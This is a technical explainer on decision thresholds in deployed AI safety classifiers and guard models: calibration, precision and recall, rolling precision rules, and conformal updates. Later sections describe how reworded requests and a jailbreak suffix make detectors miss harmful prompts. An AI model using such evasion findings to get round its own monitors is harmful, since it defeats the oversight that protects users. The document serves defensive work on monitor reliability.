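# Adaptive decision thresholds in deployed safety classifiers: how they drift and when to freeze them

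## How a safety classifier decides, and how its errors are counted

A safety classifier is a model that scores requests, outputs or posts for harm, so that a larger system can block, reroute, remove or review the worst of them. Chatbot companies use these classifiers to catch requests for help with things like weapons or hacking, and social networks use them to find posts that break their rules. The system flags an item if its score is at or above the threshold, a setting separate from the classifier. Raising the threshold reduces the number of items flagged.

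Some operators set the threshold once and leave it alone, while others let a rule adjust it based on the share of recent flags that reviewers found correct. That share is an imperfect measure of how well the classifier works because of how it is calculated from the counts.

A flag is only the decision that an item is harmful, and the action that follows varies. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one model that predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and a separate system that then deletes the post, demotes it or sends it to human reviewers. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated monitors reroute high-risk traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, to a model less capable at hacking. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Anthropic reruns some flagged requests on a less capable model and blocks others. A mistaken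 flag does the user little harm if a reviewer clears it within the hour and more if the post is deleted, so a threshold that suits one action may be a bad one for another. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the guide to the company's free moderation service, advises developers to treat scores as signals for their own policy, "not as an automatic blocking decision".

### The score, its calibration and the threshold

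Many current classifiers are themselves language models, usually called guard models. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, set out where their scores come from. The guard model reads the text along with an instruction to answer "safe" or "unsafe". Before it outputs a word it assigns every possible next word a raw value, z. The score keeps only the two permitted answers and rescales them so that they sum to one:

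score = e^z(unsafe) / (e^z(unsafe) + e^z(safe))

The result lies between 0 and 1 and looks like a probability, but it can be read as one only if it is calibrated. A score is calibrated if 80% of the items scored 0.8 really are harmful, and likewise at every other value. Researchers usually measure miscalibration by expected calibration error. They sort a model's answers into bins by how confident the model was, take the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. Liu and colleagues did this for nine guard models on twelve public datasets. The models tended to be overconfident, and several gave most of their answers with 90% to 100% confidence. Even the best-calibrated model had an average error of 14.4 percentage points on user prompts. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports an average error of 12.7 points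 for Llama Guard 4, compared with 9.5 on the same datasets for its predecessor, Llama Guard 3, which Liu and colleagues had also tested. The paper presents its own guard model, so its comparison may not be impartial.

A poorly calibrated classifier can still separate harmful items from benign ones. If every harmful item scores 0.98 and every benign item 0.97, the scores are useless as probabilities, but a threshold of 0.98 separates the two groups perfectly. A threshold works only if harmful items mostly outscore benign ones and someone has set it in the right place. Calibration matters when people treat the score as a probability, for instance when they set the threshold at 0.8 because they want to act only on items that are at least 80% likely to be harmful.

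### One day's traffic in a table

Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its classifier gives benign requests scores that follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Harmful requests follow the same curve shifted up to a mean of 3.5. (These scores are not probabilities and run well past 1.) The operator sets the threshold at 3.0, which is half a standard deviation below the harmful mean and three above the benign mean. On an average day the counts come out like this:

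| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 691 | 309 | 1,000 |
| Benign | 134 | 98,866 | 99,000 |
| Total | 825 | 99,175 | 100,000 |

Discussions of thresholds mostly use four ratios from this table. *Prevalence* is the share of traffic that is harmful, here 1,000 out of 100,000, or 1%. *Recall* is the share of harmful items that the system flags, 691 out of 1,000, or 69%. The *false positive rate* is the share of benign items that it flags, 134 out of 99,000, or 0.135%. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are harmful, 691 out of 825, or 84%.

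People confuse the false positive rate with precision because both depend on the 134 mistaken flags. The false positive rate compares those flags with all benign requests, of which they are a tiny fraction, while precision depends on their share of all flagged requests, which is about one in six. Precision also leaves out the 309 harmful requests that the classifier failed to flag.

Accuracy, the share of all items classified correctly, is nearly useless here. The classifier in the table is 99.6% accurate, but one that never flagged anything would be 99.0% accurate. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) makes the same point about guardrails for AI agents. When most records are harmless, correct negatives can keep accuracy high even if the guardrail misses substantial risk.

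### Why precision depends on the traffic

Precision follows from the other three ratios. Write N for the number of items. The harmful items number N × prevalence, and the system flags a fraction of them equal to recall. The benign items number N × (1 − prevalence), and the system flags a fraction equal to the false positive rate. Precision is the harmful flags divided by all the flags, and N cancels:

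precision = prevalence × recall / (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate)

With the figures above this gives 0.01 × 0.691 / (0.01 × 0.691 + 0.99 × 0.00135), or 84%.

The relation is easier to see in odds. The odds that a flag is correct equal the odds that any item is harmful, multiplied by the ratio of recall to the false positive rate. At 1% prevalence, the odds that an item is harmful are 1 to 99. The classifier is about 512 times as likely to flag a harmful request as a benign one, so the odds that a flag is correct are 512 to 99, or roughly 5 to 1. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on tools that predict violent re-arrest, shows that at 1% prevalence a tool needs a ratio of at least 99 for half its flags to be correct.

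Precision depends on the classifier's recall and false positive rate at its current threshold, and also on prevalence, which is set by what users send. If only 0.1% of the requests in the example were harmful, and the classifier, threshold and both rates stayed the same, precision would fall from 84% to 34%. In *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that watch AI agents, the best monitor had a recall of 95.4% and a false positive rate of 5.6%, which gave a precision of about 60% on a test set where 8.1% of cases were harmful. If 1% of cases were harmful and both rates stayed the same, precision would be 15% by the same formula.

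This can change which of two classifiers an operator should prefer. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compared a single detector of AI-generated images with an ensemble of several. At 1% prevalence, the single detector had a precision of 57% and the ensemble 13%, because the ensemble's false positive rate was 9.4 times as high.

Recall and the false positive rate also depend on which harmful and benign items arrive, so they are not fixed properties of a classifier. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) warns that tests built from benign cases chosen to be difficult can make false alarms look more common than they would be on ordinary traffic. It recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of prevalences, because operators rarely know the true prevalence.

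### What moving the threshold buys

Leave the traffic and the classifier alone and move only the threshold:

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Items flagged | Precision | Harmful items that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 84% | 0.621% | 1,456 | 58% | 159 |
| 3.0 | 69% | 0.135% | 825 | 84% | 309 |
| 3.5 | 50% | 0.023% | 523 | 96% | 500 |

Each row is an operating point, the pair of recall and false positive rate that a threshold produces on current traffic. Lowering the threshold from 3.0 to 2.5 catches 150 more harmful requests a day but wrongly flags 481 more benign ones. Raising it from 3.0 to 3.5 flags 111 fewer benign requests a day but misses 191 more harmful ones. Of the three thresholds, 3.5 has the highest precision, but it misses half of the harmful requests.

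Which of these rows is best depends on how bad a miss is compared with a mistaken flag. Suppose the operator counts a mistaken flag as a loss of 1 and a miss as a loss of λ. For an item whose probability of being harmful is p, flagging has an expected loss of 1 − p and letting it pass has an expected loss of λp. The operator should therefore flag whenever λp is at least 1 − p, which makes the best threshold p = 1/(1 + λ).

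In the example, a request that scores exactly 3.0 has a 45% chance of being harmful. Precision at that threshold is much higher, at 84%, because it averages over all the flags, including clear cases that score far above 3.0. An operator who picks 3.0 is therefore acting as if a miss were about 1.2 times as bad as a mistaken flag. That ratio is about 7 at a threshold of 2.5 and about 0.2 at 3.5, where a mistaken flag is treated as nearly five times as bad as a miss. A target of 96% precision commits the operator to this last ratio, which few people would defend for requests about weapons.

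### The same cut-off in different models

The example has one classifier with known score distributions. In practice, operators swap models and often keep a familiar cut-off such as 0.5 or 0.8. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested the effect of sharing a cut-off across six general-purpose language models. The benchmark puts seven public safety datasets into one format, with roughly 1,400 items, about half of them harmful. For each item, Hu recorded whichever answer the model gave the higher probability, "flag" or "do not flag", which amounts to a cut-off of 0.5 on the probability of "flag". At that cut-off, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the benign items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% and missed 54%.

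All six models were overconfident, by very different amounts. Hu corrected each with temperature scaling, which converts a score to log-odds, divides by a constant (the temperature) fitted on labelled data, and converts back. A temperature above 1 pulls scores towards 50%. The fitted temperature was 2.7 for OLMo and 9.0 for Llama, so a raw confidence of 99% becomes 85% for OLMo and 62% for Llama. The Llama figure is rough because the model's calibration error was still about 12 points after the correction.

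The correction changed none of the decisions at a cut-off of 0.5, because dividing log-odds by a constant keeps every item in the same order and leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged. Llama still flagged 85% of benign items, though its confidence was better calibrated. An operator who rescaled the scores but kept a cut-off of 0.8 would stop flagging every item whose score fell below 0.8 as a result.

Even a single model's false positive rate can depend heavily on the prompt. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" in the prompt, OLMo's false positive rate on a dataset of moral judgements rose from 3% to 73%.

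Dedicated guard models had fewer false alarms than the general-purpose average, but their error rates were no more uniform. Llama Guard 3 flagged 5% of benign items and missed 35% of harmful ones, while WildGuard flagged 13% and missed 11%. The benchmarks' even split of harmful and benign items also inflates precision. Llama Guard 3's error rates imply a precision of about 93% on that split and 12% when 1% of items are harmful, though ordinary traffic probably contains easier benign items than these benchmarks do.

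Other tests found similar results. In *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), which covers Southeast Asian languages and cultures, two guard models did best at a threshold near 0.1 and got worse as it rose, while the performance of Gemma-3 27B, a general-purpose model, hardly changed with the threshold. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) reports an extreme case, in which a guard that writes out its reasoning before its verdict put 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1. Moving the threshold between those values would change almost none of that guard's decisions.

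Setting the threshold by a target rate instead of a round number helps only while the inputs and the model stay the same. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) set thresholds for a false positive rate of 5% on one collection of images. Averaged over seven models, two scoring methods had false positive rates of 5.1% and 6.0% on new images from the same collection, and 19.5% and 17.4% on images from a different one.

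In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) held the prompts fixed and changed the model. They tested probes, which are simple linear classifiers that read a language model's internal states, with thresholds set to flag 1% of benign prompts. After an update to the underlying model, the false positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 cases and fell to half or less in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. For the example's 99,000 benign requests, that would mean about 15,000 mistaken flags a day instead of 1,000. The probes still ranked harmful prompts above benign ones almost exactly as well as before, so a check on ranking alone would have missed the change.

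Developers who rent a classifier face the same problem but don't control the updates. In *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, Kivlichan announced that the new model's scores track the probability of a violation more closely and will stay more consistent across future models. But in its current guide, OpenAI says it plans to keep upgrading the model and warns that custom policies built on its scores "may need recalibration over time".

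## How a rolling precision rule moves the threshold

If the threshold stays fixed while the traffic or the model changes, the error rates change. Some operators therefore use a rule to adjust the threshold. A rolling precision rule raises the threshold when recent precision is below a target and lowers it when precision is above the target. It is one of the easiest rules to run because it needs only the labels that reviewers give to flagged items.

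### One update, step by step

At each update, say once a day, the operator does the following:

1. Draw a sample of recently flagged items.
2. Have reviewers label each one as harmful or benign.
3. Compute precision over the rolling window, which is the most recent set of labelled flags.
4. Subtract that precision from the target.
5. Multiply the gap by a constant, the step size, and add the result to the threshold.
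6. If the new threshold lies outside limits chosen in advance, use the nearest limit instead.

With k for the step size and "clip" for the last step, the update is:

new threshold = clip(old threshold + k × (target − windowed precision))

This example uses the service from the previous section, which receives 100,000 requests a day, 1,000 of them harmful. The operator wants a precision of 84%. A threshold of 3.0 would achieve this, but the current threshold is 2.5. The step size is 1, and the threshold must stay between 2.0 and 3.5. Reviewers label a sample of 500 flags a day. For simplicity, we assume that each sample has exactly the same precision as all of that day's flags.

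On the first day, 289 of the 500 flags (57.8%) are harmful. The gap is 0.262, so the threshold rises to 2.762. The next day, 365 of the 500 (73.0%) are harmful. The gap is 0.110, so the threshold rises to 2.872, where precision is about 78%. The steps keep shrinking as the threshold approaches 3.0, and close to 3.0 each update removes a little over a third of the remaining distance.

The rule adds every correction to the previous threshold, so corrections accumulate. A gap of one percentage point lasting a hundred days would move the threshold by one unit, twice the distance between 2.5 and 3.0.

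### Window, step size and delay

An operator can fix the window by number of labels or by time. A 500-label window keeps the amount of evidence constant, but a service that reviews 20 flags a day needs 25 days to fill it. On the same service, a one-week window stays recent but holds only 140 labels. *How Much Is Too Much?* (Kalantari, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2025) describes the same trade-off in detecting risky driving: short windows can exaggerate noise, and long ones can hide brief, critical events. Its threshold for harsh events triggers only when the signal stays past the limit for several consecutive samples, so a single spike doesn't set it off.

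A long window also mixes flags from different thresholds. After the move from 2.5 to 2.762, some of the older flags have scores below the new threshold, and the operator can drop them from the window. The operator can't correct the window this way when the threshold falls, because nobody has labelled the items with scores between the new threshold and the old one.

Many small gaps between measured and target precision are sampling error. A dead band keeps the rule from reacting to them by leaving the threshold unchanged when the gap is within a set range, for instance two percentage points either way. In the example, the threshold would stop at 2.96 after four updates, with precision at 82%. The drawback is that precision can settle anywhere inside the band, usually on the side it came from.

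The step size is harder to choose when labels arrive late, as they do when reviewers have a backlog or users take days to appeal. Suppose the traffic stays the same, the threshold has been at 2.5 for some time, and each day's labels now arrive three days late. The first four updates all use the precision of 57.8% from the old threshold, and each adds 0.262. The threshold passes 3.0 on the second update and reaches the limit of 3.5 on the fourth. At 3.5, the classifier misses half of the harmful requests. Once labels from the higher thresholds arrive, the rule starts to lower the threshold, which falls past 3.0 to about 2.8 on the fourteenth update before rising again.

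These swings eventually die out. With a delay of four updates or more they would persist, because the rule would keep correcting errors it had already corrected. Halving the step size to 0.5 makes the rule stable for delays of up to seven updates, but also makes it respond more slowly to real changes.

### When a higher threshold lowers precision

The rule relies on precision rising with the threshold. A higher threshold drops the lowest-scoring flags, so precision rises only if those flags were harmful less often than the rest. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, show why this holds for a calibrated score. If p is an item's probability of being harmful, the expected number of mistaken flags is the sum of 1 − p over all flagged items, which makes expected precision the average p among them. Dropping the items with the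 lowest p can only raise that average. An uncalibrated score also works if higher-scoring items are at least as likely to be harmful as lower-scoring ones.

Some classifiers fail this condition near the top of their score range. For example, a classifier might react strongly to weapon names and give its highest scores to questions from history students. Out of 100 flags, 40 score just above the threshold, and 36 of these are harmful. The other 60 score higher, but only 45 of them are harmful. Overall precision is 81%. If the rule raises the threshold past the first group, precision falls to 75%, which is further below the target, so the next increase is larger. The threshold keeps rising until precision recovers or it reaches a limit.

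Bunched scores cause a milder problem. Na tested a guard whose scores were nearly all 0 or 1. With a guard like that, a precision rule could move the threshold from 0.2 to 0.9 with almost no effect, and the corrections would keep accumulating.

### Rules that hold other quantities fixed

An operator could use the same kind of feedback to hold a measure other than precision steady. The choice of measure matters most when traffic changes. Suppose the example starts at 3.0 and the number of harmful requests doubles to 2,000 out of 100,000. The table shows where each rule would settle.

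| Held fixed | What the operator must measure | New threshold | Recall | Benign items flagged | Harmful items that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision (84%) | Labels on flags | 2.75 | 77% | 295 | 451 |
| False positive rate (0.135%) | Labels on flags, total traffic | 3.00 | 69% | 132 | 617 |
| Recall (69%) | Labels on flagged and unflagged items | 3.00 | 69% | 132 | 617 |
| Flag volume (825 a day) | Number of flags | 3.73 | 41% | 9 | 1,184 |
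| Cost ratio (a miss counts as 1.25 mistaken flags) | Probability of harm near the threshold | 2.80 | 76% | 252 | 483 |

The precision rule does well here, ending up close to the rule that minimises expected cost. The volume rule does worst because it flags a smaller share of harmful requests when their number surges.

*Imbalanced Classification under Capacity Constraints* (Fraiman and Fraiman, 2026) describes such a volume rule for settings like fraud detection, where every flag leads to a costly check. The rule, which needs no labels, keeps a running average of the recent flag rate, raising the threshold when that average exceeds capacity and lowering it otherwise. The paper also proves that any cap on flags gives the same decisions as an ordinary error-minimising classifier that assumes a different prevalence. A cap therefore implicitly weighs mistaken flags against misses. At 3.73 in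 the table, it amounts to treating a mistaken flag as about 21 times as bad as a miss.

To hold the false positive rate constant, you need to know roughly how many items are benign. When harm is rare, almost all traffic is benign, so the total number of requests is a good estimate. In the original example, dividing the 134 mistaken flags by all 100,000 requests gives 0.134%, close to the true rate of 0.135%.

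Recall is much more expensive to measure. Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024), in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, built a rule for a related task, spotting inputs unlike those a model was trained on. People label every input that the system flags as unfamiliar and a random 20% of the rest. Each unfamiliar input found in that random share counts five times, to stand in for the ones nobody checked. The rule then picks the threshold that sends the fewest inputs to people while an upper confidence bound on the share of unfamiliar inputs missed stays at or below 5%. (The paper calls these misses "false positives", because it treats familiar inputs as the positive class.)

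On stable simulated and image data, the rule stayed within the 5% limit, while a version without the confidence bound exceeded it. But the rule first sends every input to people until it has enough evidence to set a threshold. This took about 1,770 inputs when 20% were unfamiliar and 14,167 when 2.5% were. If the same relationship holds at 1%, people would label about 35,000 inputs before the system made its first decision alone. The guarantee also requires traffic that doesn't change. A follow-up, *ASAT* (2025), updates the scoring function along with the threshold, but it still requires stable traffic and assumes expert labels.

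A platform could also steer by the harm that users are exposed to. In *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (2026), Tessa, Tardelli and colleagues simulated a social network of 10,000 users over 100 time steps. One of their moderators removes posts above a threshold that it resets at every step:

threshold = clip(0.7 − 0.2 × (harmfulness − reference) / reference)

If total harmfulness on the platform is 50% above the reference level, the threshold drops from 0.7 to 0.6. Unlike the precision rule, this rule makes each adjustment from 0.7, so its corrections don't accumulate and the threshold returns to 0.7 when harmfulness returns to the reference level.

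The adaptive threshold gained little over a fixed one. Tessa and colleagues scored each moderator by how far harmfulness, user activity and engagement strayed from their desired levels, so lower scores are better. On a stable platform the adaptive threshold scored 0.589 and a fixed threshold of 0.7 scored 0.645. During a surge of harmful posts the adaptive threshold was marginally worse, scoring 1.267 against 1.263. A moderator that used no feedback but matched the action to the severity of the post, from a warning up to a ban, scored 0.315 on the stable platform and 1.241 in the surge. The best moderator combined feedback with this wider choice of actions and scored 0.061 on the stable platform and 0.649 in the surge. In this simulation, having more than one action to choose from mattered more than moving the threshold. However, the moderators knew exactly how harmful each post was and learned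 the state of the platform without delay, so the results probably overstate how well any rule that relies on feedback would perform.

### Adaptive conformal inference

The best-understood rule of this kind comes from conformal prediction, a family of methods that replace a model's single answer with a set of answers. The set should contain the true answer with a chosen frequency, for example 90% of the time. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, wanted to maintain that frequency when the data change. Their method keeps one adjustable number, α, which is the error rate it uses to build the next set. A lower α gives a larger set. After each prediction the method learns the true answer and updates α:

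new α = old α + γ × (target error rate − err)

Here err is 1 if the set missed the true answer and 0 if it contained it, and γ is the step size. Gibbs and Candès used γ = 0.005. With a target error rate of 10%, a miss lowers α by 0.0045 and a hit raises it by 0.0005. Nine hits cancel one miss, so α stays level only if one set in ten misses.

Over T predictions, the average error rate differs from the target by at most (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT), where α₁ is the starting value. If α falls below 0, the method returns the set of all possible answers, which cannot miss, so the next update raises α. The reverse happens if α rises above 1. Because α stays in or near that range, the sum of all the corrections is bounded, and their average shrinks as T grows. With the values above and α₁ = 10%, the bound is about 181/T, or 1.8 percentage points after 10,000 predictions. After 1,000 predictions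 it is 18 points, which is too loose to be useful.

The bound holds for any data, even data that an adversary picks. However, it covers only the average over the whole run, so a method could miss far too often one month and far too rarely the next and still satisfy it. For this reason, *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls it a weaker guarantee than the ones available for stable data. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes*, proved that a closely related rule with a constant step never settles. Even if the data and model stay the same, there will always be later times when its sets are certain to miss the answer and others when they are certain to contain it. If the steps shrink at a suitable rate, the threshold does converge to the right value, and an operator can restore a larger step after a shift, as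 long as this happens rarely.

The precision rule looks much like Gibbs and Candès's method. They also tried an update based on a weighted average of recent errors, which is close to a rolling window, and got almost the same path for α, only smoother. But their guarantee does not carry over to the precision rule, because it requires the true answer after every prediction, and a moderation system gets labels mostly for the items it flags. They leave delayed and batched answers as an open problem.

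The proof also needs an extreme setting that cannot produce errors, and no threshold guarantees this for precision. A very high threshold may still flag benign items, or it may flag nothing, in which case no labels arrive and the threshold stays where it is. Fixed limits stop the threshold from moving ever further in one direction, but it can then sit at a limit indefinitely while precision stays off target.

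Each wrong label also widens the range in which the threshold can drift, according to Wang, Zecchin and Simeone's analysis of the same kind of update in *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (2026). With a target error rate of 10%, a correct result reported as an error widens the range nine times as much as an error reported as correct.

### The cost ratio behind a precision target

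Even if a rule holds precision exactly at its target, the target may be a poor one. The best cut-off for an item's probability of harm, given earlier as 1/(1 + λ), is the loss from a mistaken flag divided by the sum of the losses from a mistaken flag and a miss. If the two errors are equally bad, the cut-off is 50%. Operators who instead maximise F1, a common score that combines precision and recall, get a different cut-off. Muric and Minton note that for a calibrated classifier it equals half the best attainable F1, so it can't exceed 50%.

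The formula concerns the item at the threshold, known as the marginal item, and not the average flag. A target of 84% puts the threshold at 3.0, where the marginal request has only a 45% chance of being harmful, so the operator has accepted that a miss is about 1.25 times as bad as a mistaken flag. For many kinds of harm that seems far too low. Other cost ratios lead to very different thresholds on the same traffic:

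| Cost of a miss, in mistaken flags | Flag when p is at least | Threshold | Precision | Benign items flagged | Harmful items that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 44% | 3.00 | 84% | 134 | 309 |
| 10 | 9% | 2.41 | 52% | 801 | 137 |
| 100 | 1% | 1.75 | 19% | 3,992 | 40 |

An operator who thinks a miss is a hundred times as bad as a mistaken flag should accept four mistaken flags in every five.

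The weight that a fixed precision target gives a miss relative to a mistaken flag also changes with the traffic and the classifier, even though the harm done by a miss stays the same. When harmful requests doubled in the earlier comparison, holding precision at 84% raised this weight from 1.25 to about 1.5. A weaker classifier has a larger effect. If harmful requests had a mean score of 2.5 instead of 3.5, the rule would raise the threshold to about 3.4 to maintain 84% precision. The classifier would then catch only 19% of harmful requests, and a request at the threshold would have a 67% chance of being harmful, so a miss would count for only half as much as a mistaken flag.

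### Reasons to use precision anyway

The cost rule also has practical problems. Someone has to assign a numerical weight to a miss, and colleagues' weights may differ by a factor of ten. The rule also requires trustworthy probabilities for items near the threshold, and Liu and colleagues found that many guard models are poorly calibrated.

Precision is much easier to measure than recall. Cohen, Mansour and colleagues (2026), in *Online Set Learning from Precision and Recall Feedback*, distinguish two kinds of feedback that a system can learn from. For precision, someone checks whether a random flagged item should have been flagged. For recall, someone checks whether a random item that should have been flagged was, which a moderation team cannot do without first finding the harmful items its classifier missed. *Edit Discovery in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), which studies how to choose outputs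 for a human editor to check, has the same limit. Its method can control errors among the outputs it selects, but in deployment nobody observes the errors among those it skips.

Limited reviewer time is another reason to keep precision high. Fraiman and Fraiman point out that if a system flags more than reviewers can handle and they pick flags at random, the effective detection rate falls in proportion. Suppose reviewers in the example can check 825 flags a day and nothing happens to a request until they do. At a threshold of 3.0, they catch 69% of harmful requests. At 2.5, the classifier flags 84% of them, but reviewers get to only 57% of the flags and so catch 48%. This argument supports limiting the number of flags more directly than it supports high precision, and it no longer holds if reviewers start with the highest scores.

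Users have a more direct interest in precision. If one in six blocked requests was harmless, many of the people affected will complain, even if they are a tiny share of all users. For a severe action such as a permanent ban, an operator may reasonably insist that nearly every flag be correct, however much recall falls.

All of these are reasons to keep precision above a minimum, but the precision rule also lowers precision when it rises above the target. If a better classifier raises precision to 95%, the rule lowers the threshold until precision is back at 84%. An operator could instead set the threshold by weighing misses against mistaken flags, and step in only when precision drops below a floor. In the example, an operator who considers a miss as bad as ten mistaken flags would choose a threshold of 2.41 and might set the floor at 40%. A precision rule with a target of 84% would raise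 that threshold to 3.0 and let another 172 harmful requests through every day.

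## Why the same fall in precision can call for different responses

A precision rule raises the threshold whenever precision falls. In the running example, this is nearly the best response when there is less harmful traffic, but a mistake when harmful users have learned to reword their requests. Precision can fall by the same amount in both cases, and it is the rule's only input.

### What counts as threshold drift

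We judge an update by comparing the threshold with the best threshold, which is the one we would choose for current traffic using the operator's stated error limits or stated weights for each type of error. *Threshold drift* occurs when successive updates move the threshold in use further from the best threshold.

*Data drift* is a change in the traffic itself, which may move b a long way or not at all. If b moves and t doesn't, the threshold is out of date but hasn't drifted. If t moves with b, the threshold is tracking the traffic correctly, no matter how far t moves.

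A fixed threshold can also end up at a new operating point, as it did with Shire and Kim's probes. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors that read a language model's internal signals to spot jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around the model's safeguards. One detector, MTK, had its threshold set to flag 5% of curated, harmless instructions, but it flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts from real chatbot users, depending on the language model. The thresholds never moved, so this isn't threshold drift, but an operator would still need to fix it.

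In this field, "threshold" can also mean the level at which a drift detector raises an alarm and triggers retraining, rather than the score at which a classifier flags an item. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) use it this way in *Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination*, where they prove that a threshold that changes over time can do at least as well as any fixed one. The theorem is weaker than it sounds, because a sequence of thresholds can be constant, so the best sequence can't be worse than the best fixed value. It doesn't guarantee that a particular rule will find that sequence.

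In what follows, a miss counts as much as 1.25 mistaken flags, so the best threshold is initially 3.0. The precision rule has a target of 84% and can't raise the threshold above 3.5.

### Case A: less harmful traffic

Suppose harmful requests fall from 1,000 to 250 a day out of 100,000, and nothing else changes. Statisticians call this label shift, which means the classes change in frequency but the items within each class look the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of diseases that become more or less common while their symptoms stay the same.

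Recall and the false positive rate at 3.0 stay the same, so the arithmetic is:

harmful flags = 250 × 0.691 = 173

mistaken flags = 99,750 × 0.00135 = 135

precision = 173 / (173 + 135) = 56%

The precision rule raises the threshold to about 3.5, which brings precision back to 84%. At that threshold, the classifier flags 148 requests a day, 125 harmful and 23 benign, and recall is 50%.

The best threshold rises too. It is the score at which the odds of harm are 0.8 to 1, because a miss counts as much as 1.25 mistaken flags and 1/1.25 is 0.8. In the example, the harmful bell curve at a score of s is e^(3.5s − 6.125) times as high as the benign one, or 79 times as high at 3.0. When benign requests outnumbered harmful ones by 99 to 1, a request scoring 3.0 had odds of harm of 79/99, or 0.8. Now that the ratio is 399 to 1, the odds are 79/399, or 0.2. The odds return to 0.8 at a score of 3.4,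 where the harmful curve is about 320 times as high as the benign one.

The rule is therefore nearly right. If each miss counts as 1.25 and each mistaken flag as 1, the daily loss would be 231 with the threshold left at 3.0, 179 at the rule's 3.5, and 177 at the best threshold, 3.4. The best threshold rises by 0.4 however the operator weighs misses against mistaken flags. For example, an operator who thinks a miss is as bad as ten mistaken flags should raise the threshold from 2.41 to 2.81.

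### Case B: reworded harmful requests

Now suppose there are still 1,000 harmful requests a day, but the people sending them have learned to make them sound more innocent. The mean score of harmful requests falls from 3.5 to 2.5. At a threshold of 3.0, recall drops from 69% to 31%:

harmful flags = 1,000 × 0.3085 = 308.5

mistaken flags = 99,000 × 0.00135 = 133.6

precision = 308.5 / (308.5 + 133.6) = 70%

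The rule again raises the threshold, to 3.38, where the classifier flags 189 harmful and 36 benign requests. Precision returns to 84%, but recall drops to 19%. Compared with leaving the threshold alone, the update lets through 119 more harmful requests each day and flags 98 fewer benign ones.

The best threshold is still 3.0. A score of 3.0 used to be half a standard deviation below the harmful mean and is now half a standard deviation above it, so the harmful curve has the same height there as before. The benign curve hasn't changed, so a request scoring 3.0 still has a 45% chance of being harmful.

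That exact match is a coincidence. If misses were weighted differently against mistaken flags, the best threshold would move, sometimes down. When a miss is as bad as ten mistaken flags, for example, the best threshold falls from 2.41 to 2.17. A precision rule that started at 2.41 and aimed to keep the 52% precision it had there would instead raise the threshold to 2.64.

No threshold can restore the classifier's earlier performance. To catch 69% of harmful requests again, the operator would have to lower the threshold to 2.0, which would wrongly flag 2,252 benign requests a day. The remedy is to retrain the classifier on the new wording.

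Rewording can do much more harm than this. Tehabsim and colleagues placed each of 850 harmful requests in a published jailbreak template, with and without the odd-looking suffix that the attack adds. Using Llama 3's internal states, MTK caught 96.9% of the requests without the suffix and 0.7% with it, at the same threshold. On Mistral, the suffix made almost no difference.

### Four other causes

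In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) points out that once a language model is in use, the prompts, the model itself, its tools, user feedback and the refusal policy may all change. The standards of the people who label the flags, which Xie doesn't list, can change too.

Precision can fall because more benign traffic looks harmful. Suppose students in a new security course send 2,000 benign requests a day about hacking, replacing 2,000 ordinary ones. Their requests score 2.0 on average, compared with 0 for the ones they replace. At a threshold of 3.0, the classifier flags 317 of them, and precision falls to 61%. The rule would have to raise the threshold to 3.86 to restore precision to 84%, so it stops at its limit of 3.5. The best threshold rises only to 3.3. If the operator can identify the students' traffic, it could set a separate threshold for them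 and keep everyone else's at 3.0.

Tehabsim and colleagues show how much a higher threshold can reduce detection in this situation. When they reset MTK's threshold on Llama 2 so that it flagged about 5% of real users' harmless prompts, its average detection rate over twelve kinds of jailbreak fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. For one kind, a small rise in the threshold lowered the detection rate from 100% to 11.4%, while the share of harmless prompts flagged fell only from 7.6% to 5.4%.

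If a new classifier version adds 0.5 to every score, a threshold of 3.0 does what 2.5 did before. Precision falls to 58%, and the rule raises the threshold to 3.5. This is the right response because it restores the old recall and false positive rate, but the rule takes several updates to get there. The operator could set the right threshold from the start by running the new version on labelled items before release. If the new version is also worse at separating harmful from benign requests, this is closer to case B.

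Suppose the operator changes its policy to allow some requests that it used to forbid, and these make up one in five of the formerly harmful requests at every score. Precision at a threshold of 3.0 falls to 67%. The rule can no longer reach its target, because even among the highest-scoring requests only 80% break the new policy. It raises the threshold to 3.5 and keeps it there, with a precision of 76%, although the best threshold rises only slightly, to 3.1. The operator should retrain the classifier on the new policy and relabel any flags in the window that reviewers judged under the old one.

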